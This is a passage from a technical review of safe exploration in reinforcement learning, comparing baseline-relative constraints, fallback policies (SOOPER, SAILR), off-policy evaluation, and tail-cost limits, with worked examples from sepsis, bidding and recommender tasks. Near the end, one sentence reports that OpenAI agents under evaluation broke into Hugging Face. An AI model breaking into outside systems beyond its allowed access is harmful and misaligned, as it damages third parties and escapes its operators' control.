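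The first assumption is that from any state, under any policy, the expected time to reach any other state is at most half an episode. Otherwise the learner might wait indefinitely for the state in which it is supposed to resume. The damage would be limited, since the learner follows the baseline while it waits. The safety proof doesn't need this assumption, so violating it can slow or stop the learner's progress but doesn't make the learner unsafe.

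The second assumption makes the algorithm safe. It requires that no single action, in any state and followed by any policy, lose more than η/2. Xu and colleagues explain that a limit of η wouldn't work because, if one action could use up the entire budget, then after even a tiny loss the learner couldn't risk another exploratory step in that episode.

This assumption fails on many live systems, where one wrong dose can kill a patient or one wrong command can break a machine. It fails even in the two-step example, where y loses 2. A budget of 1 would rule out y if its value were known, but it isn't, so the algorithm would allow y at the first step, when the tally is still zero. To satisfy the assumption, η has to be at least 4, and a budget of 4 permits y in every episode. The algorithm checks only past losses and relies on the assumption to limit the loss from the next action, so it can only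 enforce budgets at least twice as large as the worst single mistake.

### Simulated patients

The main experiment simulated the treatment of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. Earlier researchers had built the model from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital patients. It has 750 patient states and 25 actions, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each episode had 20 steps and ended with a positive reward if the patient survived and a negative one if the patient died. Xu and colleagues tested budgets between 0.078 and 0.119, running 50,000 episodes at least four times for each. If survival counts as 1 and death as −1, a budget of 0.1 corresponds to five percentage points in the survival rate.

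The new algorithm's regret levelled off at a similar rate to that of UCBVI and CUCB-VI, the episodic version of Garcelon and colleagues' conservative algorithm. The new algorithm satisfied its constraint most of the time at every budget, while the other two broke it far more often. CUCB-VI is designed only for the cumulative constraint.

The deficit compares averages, so a patient may recover after a treatment that broke the limit or die after one that had no deficit. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the harm when they say that each violation means a patient received a failed treatment or suffered an adverse outcome.

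Xu and colleagues started the algorithms with data from 500 randomly generated episodes, or at most 10,000 steps. There are 18,750 combinations of state and action, so each had less than one observation on average. A baseline learned from so little data is probably poor, and staying close to it protects the first patients much less than staying close to an experienced doctor would.

The simulation also can't satisfy the reachability assumption. With 750 states, at least one of them takes up no more than 1/750 of the time in the long run, whatever the policy, so visits to it are at least 750 steps apart on average, while the assumption allows ten. The good results are encouraging because they show that the algorithm can work where the theory doesn't apply, but they don't test the theory.

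Xu and colleagues describe the constraint's effect on regret as negligible, because it multiplies the regret by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. But this factor is very large in their bound. For the sepsis task with η = 0.1, the term the constraint adds is about a million times the leading term for unconstrained learning. The evidence that the constraint adds little regret comes from the simulations.

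A second experiment simulated HIV treatment. Six continuous variables described each patient, and every five days the learner chose one of four combinations of two drug types, for 200 decisions. With continuous variables, a patient never returns to exactly the same state, so the learner resumed exploring when the patient's state came close enough to the recorded one. The learner used neural networks instead of tables for its estimates, and the proofs don't cover this version.

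Compared with ordinary Q-learning, which sometimes picks actions at random, the new algorithm greatly reduced the number of violations. The best returns over 1,000 episodes, in millions, were:

| Method | Highest discounted return |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, budget 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Xu and colleagues, budget 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Xu and colleagues, budget 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
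| Ordinary Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

Conservative Q-learning always follows the cautious baseline, so it never has a deficit. Xu and colleagues conclude that planned exploration improves on it, but the table only weakly supports this. The differences are small compared with the stated uncertainty. Planned exploration also did worse than conservative Q-learning under one of the three budgets, and it did best under the tightest one. Exploration seems to have had little effect on this task, good or bad.

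Another test of the algorithm used an inventory task with a warehouse for five items and episodes of 20 months. Regret rose steadily at first because the baseline often had to take over, then levelled off as the learner gathered data. The algorithm almost always met the constraint.

### SOOPER's test before each action

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes. SOOPER includes the proposed action in its check, so it doesn't need to assume that every individual action keeps within the safety limit. It needs a fallback policy that is already safe, which can come from a simulator or logged data.

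Before each action, SOOPER adds up two quantities:

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the fallback policy.

If the sum is below the budget d, the learner takes its action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. (Later costs count for slightly less than earlier ones in the exact formula, which the example below leaves out.)

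To estimate the remaining cost, SOOPER uses all the data so far to train several neural networks that each predict the system's next state. Their predictions diverge more where data are scarce. SOOPER simulates the fallback policy with this learned model and adds a penalty at each step in proportion to the divergence.

Suppose the budget is d = 10:

| | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 4 | 5 |
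| Predicted cost of the proposed action | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted cost of the fallback policy afterwards | 2 | 3 |
| Penalty for uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 9 | 11 |
| Result | take the action | hand over |

At step 7, the proposed action fails the test. Handing over to the fallback policy is still safe, because the sum at step 6, a cautious estimate of 9, already included the cost of following that policy from step 7 onwards. The same reasoning works at every step, so the learner can always finish the episode within the budget, on average.

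Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most d in every episode. The proof assumes that the system responds smoothly to changes in state and action, with known bounds on how fast the response can change, and that random disturbances are normally distributed. Without smoothness, an untried action would keep its high penalty, and SOOPER would never allow it.

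### An absolute budget

SOOPER's budget d is fixed and does not depend on the fallback policy's cost. If the fallback policy has an expected cost of 3 and the budget is 10, the learner may incur more than three times that cost in every episode without breaking the constraint. The test also ignores reward, so the learner can earn less than the fallback policy would have.

In the two-step example, let the cost be 1 if the equipment breaks and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of z is 0.02. Given this value, a learner would reject z under a budget of 0.01 and accept it under a budget of 0.05. Hans and colleagues' test rejects z however rarely it breaks the equipment. Action y never breaks anything, so it meets any positive budget.

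An owner who knows V_b can make the budget relative by turning the floor into a cost budget, d = H − F, with 1 minus the reward as the cost of each step. Without discounting, SOOPER's test then becomes

reward so far + pessimistic value of taking this action and then following the baseline > F.

On the example's larger reward scale, with F = 9 and known values, x passes with 11, y fails with 8 and z passes with 11.76. A deficit budget of 1 gives the same results. The two rules differ later in an episode, because the check against F lets early gains, including lucky ones, offset later losses. A patient who happened to respond well to the first step could get a worse second step than the deficit rule would permit.

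### How SOOPER learns and how well it works

Refusing actions doesn't by itself teach the learner to propose better ones. SOOPER therefore trains the learner inside its model of the system, where unsafe behaviour harms nobody. A simulated episode ends whenever the test would trigger the fallback policy, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would go on to earn. This encourages the learner to look for actions that pass the test and earn more than the fallback policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states also encourages it to gather useful data. When Wendl and colleagues left out these early endings on two tasks, the learner kept incurring high costs because it couldn't learn from its training that the fallback policy had stepped in.

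The benchmark tasks included a pole on a cart, a walking humanoid, a simulated race car and robots from Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback policy in a simulator with altered physics, such as a different pole length. Learning then continued under the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all the tasks, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. The comparison included two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual method, neither of which guarantees safety during training.

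Each cost measurement in these tests was an average over 128 runs, unless Wendl and colleagues stated otherwise. An average suits a guarantee about expected cost, but it doesn't show how bad the worst runs were.

They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER learned to earn roughly twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The cost of touching a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have touched one and still stayed within the limit. In another test, they trained the fallback policy on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

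The quality of the fallback policy affects learning as well as safety. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. Learners that started from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes, even when a good fallback policy protected them. SOOPER did much better when it started from the policy trained on the larger goal. An old controller that already does the job reasonably well is therefore more useful to the learner than one that only stops the system in an emergency.

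### Advantage-based intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) had already combined a check on single actions with long-run values in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their algorithm, SAILR, uses an action's *advantage*, the difference between its long-run value and that of following the fallback policy from the same state. This is the per-step loss again, but measured in safety cost, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. If the proposed action would raise the expected cost by more than a threshold, SAILR switches to the fallback policy.

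The check is therefore relative to the fallback policy, unlike SOOPER's, but it applies to each action separately, with no running total. The per-step identity implies that the expected cost of an episode of H steps can exceed the fallback policy's by up to H times the threshold. With 20 steps and a threshold of 0.05, the expected cost could rise by 1. To keep the total increase to 0.05, the owner would have to set the threshold at 0.0025, which might block a useful action even when the total would have stayed well below 0.05.

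SAILR also penalises the learner for every action that triggers an intervention. Because the penalty is part of the reward, any ordinary learning algorithm can train the learner, which gradually stops proposing such actions. In experiments, Wagener and colleagues recorded far fewer violations during training than with standard methods, and the final policy could run safely without intervention. This is an advantage over the many filters that have to stay in place for as long as the system runs. However, Wagener and colleagues explain that the more often the intervention rule would interrupt the true best policy, the more reward the learner may lose.

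Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR guarantees good final performance only if interventions become rare, and that it doesn't state conditions under which they will. They also point out that SAILR's designer has to choose the penalty by hand, whereas SOOPER calculates the corresponding reward from the fallback policy's value. In their benchmarks, SOOPER did at least as well as SAILR wherever SAILR stayed safe, though they developed SOOPER themselves.

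### Testing a policy on many possible systems

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, moves the check back to the start of the episode. The method samples several models of the system, all plausible given the data, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within the limit in all of them. If the limit is 10 and five models predict costs of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 11, the method rejects the policy, although the average is 7.8.

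With enough models, at least one is probably close to the real system, and a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in that one. Vignola and colleagues lower the cost limit slightly to cover the remaining difference between that model and the real system. Their formula for how many models are needed can give very large numbers, but far fewer were enough in practice.

They criticise methods such as SOOPER for being overcautious and for needing a carefully tuned exploration bonus. Their method instead requires each policy to visit a minimum amount of uncertain territory. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, there is little left to learn, and exploration stops.

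The method met the cost limit in every round of learning, across five random seeds, on two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. On a physical race car, with three seeds, the full method improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average cost estimate had higher costs during training. Because the check comes before the episode, the method does not hand over control, as SOOPER does, if costs start to rise while the car is moving.

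## Testing a new policy on logged data before it acts

Vignola and colleagues test a policy on sampled models of the system before they run it. An operator who has no such models but has years of logs from the baseline can instead use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected. This test doesn't expose any patient or customer to the new policy.

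### Reweighting logged outcomes

The usual method is *importance sampling*, which counts a logged episode more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely than the baseline to act that way. With n logged episodes, the estimated value of a policy π is

(w_1 · G_1 + w_2 · G_2 + … + w_n · G_n) / n,

where G_i is the total reward of episode i. The weight w_i is the product, over all steps of the episode, of the ratio

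(probability that π takes the logged action) / (probability that the baseline takes it).

The system responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its transition probabilities cancel and the operator doesn't need to know them. The estimate is still correct on average when the logs record only part of the system's state, as Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*.

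In the two-step example, suppose the logs come from operators who used x with probability 0.1 in each episode and the baseline's action otherwise. To evaluate a policy that always uses x, we give the x episodes a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and all others a weight of 0. If x occurs in 100 of 1,000 episodes, the estimate is 100 × 10 × 11 / 1,000 = 11, which is correct. If x happens to occur in 80 or 120 episodes instead, the estimate is 8.8 or 13.2, even though x earns 11 every time.

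### How much evidence a margin needs

To compare the new policy with the floor, the operator needs a lower confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for independent observations between 0 and a maximum B. The average of n observations exceeds the true mean by m or more with probability at most exp(−2nm²/B²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = B² · ln(1/δ) / (2m²).

In the two-step example, an episode earns between 0 and 12. With δ = 0.05 and direct observation of the new policy, a margin of 1 requires 216 episodes and a margin of 0.1 requires about 21,600. Action x is worth 2 more than the floor of 9, so a margin of 2 is enough, which requires 54 episodes. A policy worth 9.1 is only 0.1 above the floor, so it would need about 21,600.

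Logs from another policy are weaker evidence. In the logs above, a weighted reward can be as high as 120, and the required number of episodes grows with the square of this maximum. Several of the methods below therefore use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes account of how much the observations actually vary. Its margin is approximately

√(2 · variance · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7B · ln(2/δ) / (3n).

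| Evidence about x | Inequality | Episodes for a margin of 1 | Episodes for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that all use x | Hoeffding | 216 | 21,600 |
| Episodes that all use x | Empirical Bernstein | 105 | 1,030 |
| Logs with x in a tenth of episodes | Hoeffding | 21,600 | 2.2 million |
| Logs with x in a tenth of episodes | Empirical Bernstein | 10,000 | 820,000 |

Since x always earns 11, its directly observed rewards have no variance, and only the last term of the margin remains. In the logs, the weighted reward is 110 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest, so all the variance comes from the weights.

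### Why long episodes are hard to evaluate

In an episode with many steps, the ratios multiply. Suppose there are two possible actions at every step and the baseline picks each with probability 0.5. The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared weight, which grows with both the length of the episode and the difference between the policies:

| New policy's probability of the first action | Average squared weight, 1 step | Average squared weight, 20 steps |
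|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,050,000 |

Guo and colleagues prove that this can make an estimate too noisy to be useful. In their example, the reward is 1 if the learner takes the first action H times in a row and 0 otherwise. A policy that always takes the first action has a value of 1, but a baseline that picks at random succeeds in an average of one episode out of 2^H. The variance of the estimate from n logged episodes is (2^H − 1)/n. With 20 steps, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 105 million episodes. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a more general result that, under some additional assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with episode length.

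Two common corrections don't solve the problem. One divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which makes the estimate more stable but biased. In the example of Guo and colleagues, this estimate is 0 until the logs contain a perfect episode and 1 from then on. After a million 20-step episodes, it still has a 39% chance of being 0.

The other correction weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, because later actions can't have affected it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance and gives conditions under which it does.

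Changing fewer decisions helps more. A step where both policies behave identically contributes a ratio of 1, so a long episode in which the new policy changes only three decisions is as easy to evaluate as a three-step episode. Guo and colleagues simulated a taxi whose policy chose routines of up to three moves instead of single moves, which reduced the squared error of the estimate by about a factor of ten. Splitting each trip at pick-up reduced the error by a similar amount. The split works because the pick-up point is random and doesn't depend on how the taxi drove there.

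### Switching a production ranker

For a search engine, each query can count as an episode with a single decision, so there is only one ratio. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, designed their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) for such systems. They argue that the conservative algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues is too slow for realistic search problems, because it solves an optimisation problem before every action. SEA works as follows:

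1. The deployed policy, which at first is the baseline, answers each query. The system logs the query, the ranking, the probability of choosing that ranking and the user's clicks.
2. SEA trains a new policy on these logs. It divides each reward by the logged probability, so that rarely shown rankings count for more.
3. From the same logs, it computes a lower confidence bound for the new policy and an upper one for the deployed policy.
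4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the new policy takes over. It then becomes the standard for the next switch.

The new policy explores because it shows rankings that the deployed policy rarely or never showed. The rule allows no tolerance, so it needs more evidence than a comparison with a floor would. If the deployed policy is worth 10 and the new one 11, the margin of error on each estimate has to shrink to 0.5 before the new policy can replace the deployed one.

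Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any one time SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% at their setting of δ = 0.05. This guarantee doesn't limit the chance of at least one mistake over a million rounds, although they saw no harmful switch in their tests.

Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on three text-classification datasets and three document-ranking datasets with simulated clicks. They trained the baselines on 1% of the classification data and 0.1% of the ranking data, so the baselines were weak. When clicks reflected relevance accurately, SEA learned better rankings than a method trained only on the baseline's logs. On a Microsoft dataset, for example, SEA scored 0.43 and the other method scored 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.

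They also tested almost random clicks, where users clicked 60% of the most relevant documents they looked at and 40% of the irrelevant ones. SEA then never deployed a new ranker in ten million rounds. The final scores were:

| Dataset | SEA | Online learning without a safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Yahoo | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Istella | 0.64 | 0.60 |

SEA's caution avoided a loss on the Istella data but gave up a gain on the other two datasets. A variant that compared the estimates without margins also stayed at or above the baseline in practice, and it often learned faster. This suggests that the margins were wider than these tasks required. But the baselines were so weak that a trained policy was likely to improve on them, so the variant might do worse against a well-tuned production system.

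### Testing several candidates at once

SEA trains the new policy on the same logs it uses to test that policy. As with StepMix, ordinary confidence bounds don't account for a choice based on the test data, and SEA's proof doesn't address this problem.

Testing more candidate policies raises the chance of wrongly approving at least one. Suppose an operator tests 20 policies, none better than the baseline, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving its policy. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one policy passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

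*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) tests policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, such as a policy of showing an advertisement to people with a high predicted response. It randomly splits the data into a small part for choosing promising cutoffs and a large part for testing them, and it can test several. An earlier method also split the data but tested only one cutoff, so the operator kept the baseline unnecessarily if the wrong one was chosen from the small part.

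To do so safely, it widens the margins until the lower bounds all hold at once with the required probability. The amount of widening depends on how the errors are correlated. Cutoffs of 50 and 51 select almost the same people for treatment, so their estimates tend to err in the same direction, and testing both adds little risk.

CSPI-MT also estimates the difference between each candidate and the baseline directly, so it doesn't require the baseline's value. In tests on synthetic data and data from French job-counselling services, its error rate was close to the permitted rate, and it found real improvements more often than existing methods did. This advantage was greatest when the safety requirement was strict and the data were noisy. The guarantee is exact only as the number of observations approaches infinity.

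### Copying the baseline where data are thin

When a system has many states and actions, its logs will contain good evidence about some and almost none about others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes, 2019) lets the new policy differ from the baseline only where the logs support a change. The method counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action in that state. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

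Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions in some state with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the third has too few logged examples. The new policy keeps the third action at 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.9 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. A variant allows the third action any probability up to 0.1.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the main version of their method produces a policy about as good as the baseline or better. On randomly generated problems, their methods were safer than existing ones and had better average performance. They also used a fixed dataset to train a neural-network version on a navigation task.

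A policy can meet a performance limit and still reach dangerous states. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) therefore add a *shield*. Much like the safety function of Hans and colleagues, the shield restricts the learner to actions that are provably safe under a model of the dangers, which they build from the logs and from knowledge of which states are safe. The shield improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

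### Actions the baseline never took

If the baseline never takes an action, that action has zero probability in the logs. Baseline bootstrapping keeps the probability at zero, so the new policy never tries the action either. Importance sampling gives no logged episode any weight for the action. In the two-step example, logs that contain only the baseline's own action give an estimate of 0 for each of x, y and z.

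This problem arises in recommender systems whenever someone adds a new song or film. A model can predict the new item's reward from its features, but the prediction may be badly wrong. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* measured the consequences, using a performance floor of 95% of the baseline's value.

The study's first remedy, Safe OPG, trains a policy on half of the logs and uses the other half to check the lower confidence bound on its performance. If the bound is below the floor, training moves the policy closer to the baseline. The check effectively assigns every new action zero reward, so a policy can give new actions 5% of its choices, or more if its other choices improve on the baseline enough to compensate.

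In a simulation with 800 old films and 200 new ones, Safe OPG never fell below the performance floor, while the standard methods often did. But it hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the baseline was worse than random choice.

The study therefore proposes DEPSUE, which spreads the exploration over several deployments. For deployment k, DEPSUE adds the observed average rewards of all earlier deployments to the lower bound for the new policy, and the sum must exceed k times the floor. With a baseline value of 10, the floor is 9.5. If the first policy earns 10.5, the second policy's lower bound only has to exceed 2 × 9.5 − 10.5 = 8.5, so the second policy has more room to try new actions. The logs from that deployment then contain evidence about those actions.

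A second experiment used the task of assigning labels to documents, with 8,000 old labels and 2,000 new ones. Each row gives results for a poor, a medium and a near-optimal baseline, in that order:

| Method | Runs below the floor, out of 30 | Value relative to the baseline | Share of new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from logs | 30, 30, 30 | 0.84, 0.67, 0.56 | 17%, 12%, 13% |
| Baseline 95% of the time, random new label 5% | 0, 0, 0 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 5%, 5%, 5% |
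| Safe OPG (one deployment) | 0, 0, 0 | 1.09, 1.10, 1.04 | 9%, 3%, 1% |
| DEPSUE (five deployments) | 0, 0, 2 | 1.03, 1.01, 0.97 | 11%, 7%, 2% |

DEPSUE tried more new labels than Safe OPG with every baseline. The study describes DEPSUE as satisfying the constraint perfectly, despite the two violations with the near-optimal baseline. With that baseline, the simple rule of trying a random new label 5% of the time did better on all three measures. Like Zonlex's fixed share of test visitors, the rule also needs no evidence to meet the floor. DEPSUE is more useful when the baseline is mediocre, because improvements elsewhere can then offset any losses from exploration.

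DEPSUE's constraint is cumulative, like that of Wu and colleagues, so a later deployment may fall below the floor.

### Checking before every episode

A learner can also run an off-policy check before each episode. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) do this in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* with COPTIMIST, an algorithm for the cumulative constraint. COPTIMIST can handle continuous states and actions because, unlike CUCB-VI, it doesn't have to estimate how the system moves between states. That estimate is practical only when there are few states.

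Before each episode, COPTIMIST picks the policy with the highest upper confidence bound and runs it if it passes the same check as in CUCB-VI. The estimates for this check combine episodes from all earlier policies. COPTIMIST weights each episode by dividing the episode's probability under the new policy by its average probability under the policies that produced the data. A weight is large only if none of the earlier policies was likely to produce that episode. If a tenth of the data came from the new policy, no weight can exceed 10, however long the episode. COPTIMIST also caps the weights, which adds some bias but reduces the variance.

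Daoudi and colleagues prove that the constraint holds throughout learning with high probability, provided the policies overlap enough. On a small grid, COPTIMIST never broke the constraint, though CUCB-VI learned with less regret. In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill in episodes of 300 steps, the theoretical margins made COPTIMIST far too cautious, so Daoudi and colleagues limited them to 20. The baseline had a value of 17. COPTIMIST still met the constraint, but the proof doesn't cover this manually chosen limit, and the constraint required only half of the baseline's performance.

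For larger tasks, Daoudi and colleagues replaced importance sampling with neural networks that estimate a policy's value from logged transitions. On a pole-balancing task, the learner with this check stayed close to the baseline early on, while the same learner without it fell far below the baseline. On two simulated robots, a similar method was safe most of the time. The networks tended to overestimate values, so they had to tighten the constraint to compensate. These results are averages over three runs.

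### Choosing how far to move from the baseline

The checks in SEA and COPTIMIST either accept a policy or reject it, but an operator can also move only part of the way towards a new policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) restricts every update to a neighbourhood of the current policy and proves that performance then improves steadily, though the operator still has to know how large a move is safe. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard methods.

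Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the logs to set the size of the move. Given a safe policy and an untested one, they form a blend in which each action's probability is proportional to the smaller of

- its probability under the untested policy, and
- β times its probability under the safe policy.

Suppose the safe policy picks actions A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the untested policy picks them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. As β rises, the blend moves from one to the other:

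| β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The operator sets a tolerated failure rate α, such as 5%. For each β, starting with the smallest, the method estimates the blend's failure rate by reweighting the failures in the safe policy's logs and adding one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome. It selects the last β before the estimate first exceeds α. The order matters because choosing the largest β that looks safe, even if a smaller one failed the test, would favour blends whose risk the logs happen to understate.

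When all the weights are equal, 19 logged cases with no failures satisfy a tolerance of 5%, because counting the imaginary failure makes the rate 1 in 20. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 600 cases for a margin of 0.05. The conformal method needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average risk over all the logs the operator might have collected, so an operator whose logs happen to contain unusually few failures can end up with a policy that fails more often than α. The proven limit is also slightly above α, by an amount that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one logged case were different.

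The method controls a separate loss, but an operator can use it to enforce a floor on reward. In the two-step example, if the loss is 1 − reward/12, a floor of 9 corresponds to α = 0.25. The blend can't include actions that the safe policy never takes, since β times zero is zero. The operator also has to recalibrate if the mix of cases changes.

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues used the method to choose training examples from three datasets, where some examples broke an artificial constraint. The method kept violations at the target of 20% while the trained model's errors fell. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecule design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate control led to slightly better final designs because the model wasted fewer trials, but only when the tolerated rate of infeasible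 proposals was above 60%. That rate is acceptable if a failure only wastes a test, but it is far too high if a failure harms a patient.

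## Which definition suits which live system

Which of these definitions suits a system depends on facts the operator usually knows or can find out, such as who bears a loss and whether anyone can repair the damage. Five questions cover most of these facts.

### Can one action do irreversible damage?

Action z in the two-step example has the highest average, so a learner that chooses actions only by their averages will use it as often as possible. With a 2% risk per use, a breakage is more likely than not by the 35th use.

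The average also assumes that every episode starts with working equipment. If nobody can replace it, the learner gets 49 good uses on average before it breaks, earning 49 × 12 = 588 in total. The baseline passes that total after 59 episodes and keeps earning.

The owner could include the price of a replacement in the reward. If a replacement costs R, z is worth 11.76 − 0.02R, which is less than the baseline's 10 once R exceeds 88. This works well for a machine with a market price, provided the learner knows how often it breaks, but it doesn't work for a patient's death.

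Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average across all episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the budget. If 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the overall average is 10, but the average for the worst 10% is 100.

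They trained five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to navigate among hazards, with a budget of 25 per episode. Each final policy then ran for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time. On one task, where all five algorithms ran, the results were:

| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
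| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its mean cost within the budget, but it lost most of the reward in doing so. Its worst tenth of episodes still had a higher cost than the worst tenth for the three algorithms with the highest rewards. Those episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of CPO's total cost, while the other 90% had an average cost below 6. On the two other navigation tasks, the cost of the worst tenth was between 10 and 18 times the budget.

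Stricter constraints didn't solve the problem on these tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds in 38 training runs, including some that targeted the worst episodes directly. Reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed far above the budget. They had more success with simulated running robots that had to obey a speed limit. Their method was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four speed-limit tasks, and in single-run tests some standard algorithms became tail-safe when trained with a lower budget. This is probably because a robot can run below the speed limit and still earn a high reward, whereas on the other tasks hazards may lie on the way to a goal.

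Most of these results come from three training runs or fewer, and they describe final policies, so they don't measure harm during exploration. They do show that a limit on mean cost can leave the worst episodes almost uncontrolled.

Even a limit on the average reward of the worst 10% of episodes can fail to rule out z. The equipment breaks in a fifth of those episodes and the rest earn 12, so the average is 9.6, above the floor of 9. The owner would have to average over less than the worst 8% to reject z.

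A system that a single action can ruin needs a safety function. The strict version from Hans and colleagues rules out any action with any chance of damage. On a real plant, that might exclude every action, including the baseline's own. The best alternative is to limit the total risk. If the owner accepts a 1% chance of a breakage over 1,000 uses, each use may carry a risk of about one in 100,000. Confirming such a low risk by trial with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 uses without a breakage, so the operator needs evidence from a source other than trials.

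### Does the reward record the harm?

In automated bidding, software sets an advertiser's bids throughout the day, and the reward is the total value of the advertising space it wins. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) studied this problem at Alibaba and argue in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* that a safety function for single actions is unsuitable there. They warn that bidding too high for too long uses up the budget quickly at a high cost per customer, while bidding too low leaves much of the budget unspent. A single odd bid does little harm as long as the day's total stays high. They therefore require the exploration policy's value to be at least the floor F = V_b − κ, where V_b is the value of the policy already in use and κ is a fixed amount.

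The floor works here because the reward measures what the advertiser cares about. It says nothing about the website's users or other advertisers. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* describes a way to add such interests to a check on logged data. In this 2026 paper, a new policy for an advertising marketplace must raise revenue per opportunity by at least 0.5% over the baseline. It must also keep at least 97% of the baseline's clicks and at least 97% of its score for

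clicks + 10 × conversions,

where a conversion is an outcome that the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. Suppose the baseline produces 1,000 clicks and 50 conversions, a score of 1,500. A policy that produces 980 clicks and 45 conversions keeps 98% of the clicks, but its score is 1,430, or 95% of the baseline's. It fails however much revenue it brings in.

Separate limits can only cover harm that someone has thought to measure. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. A task score may not record such harm to outsiders.

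To limit harm that nobody measures, the operator can limit how far the learner departs from the baseline. If the baseline runs in a randomly chosen 99% of episodes, the probability of any event in an episode, measured or not, can rise by at most one percentage point. A floor on reward sets no such limit. But the learner still runs in 10,000 of every million episodes, so it also helps to restrict what it can control. Rawat finds that production systems usually do this. At Meta, for example, the learner tunes the parameters of an existing bidding controller, and only the tuned controller goes into service. That controller can set bad bids, but it has no way to break into another company's servers.

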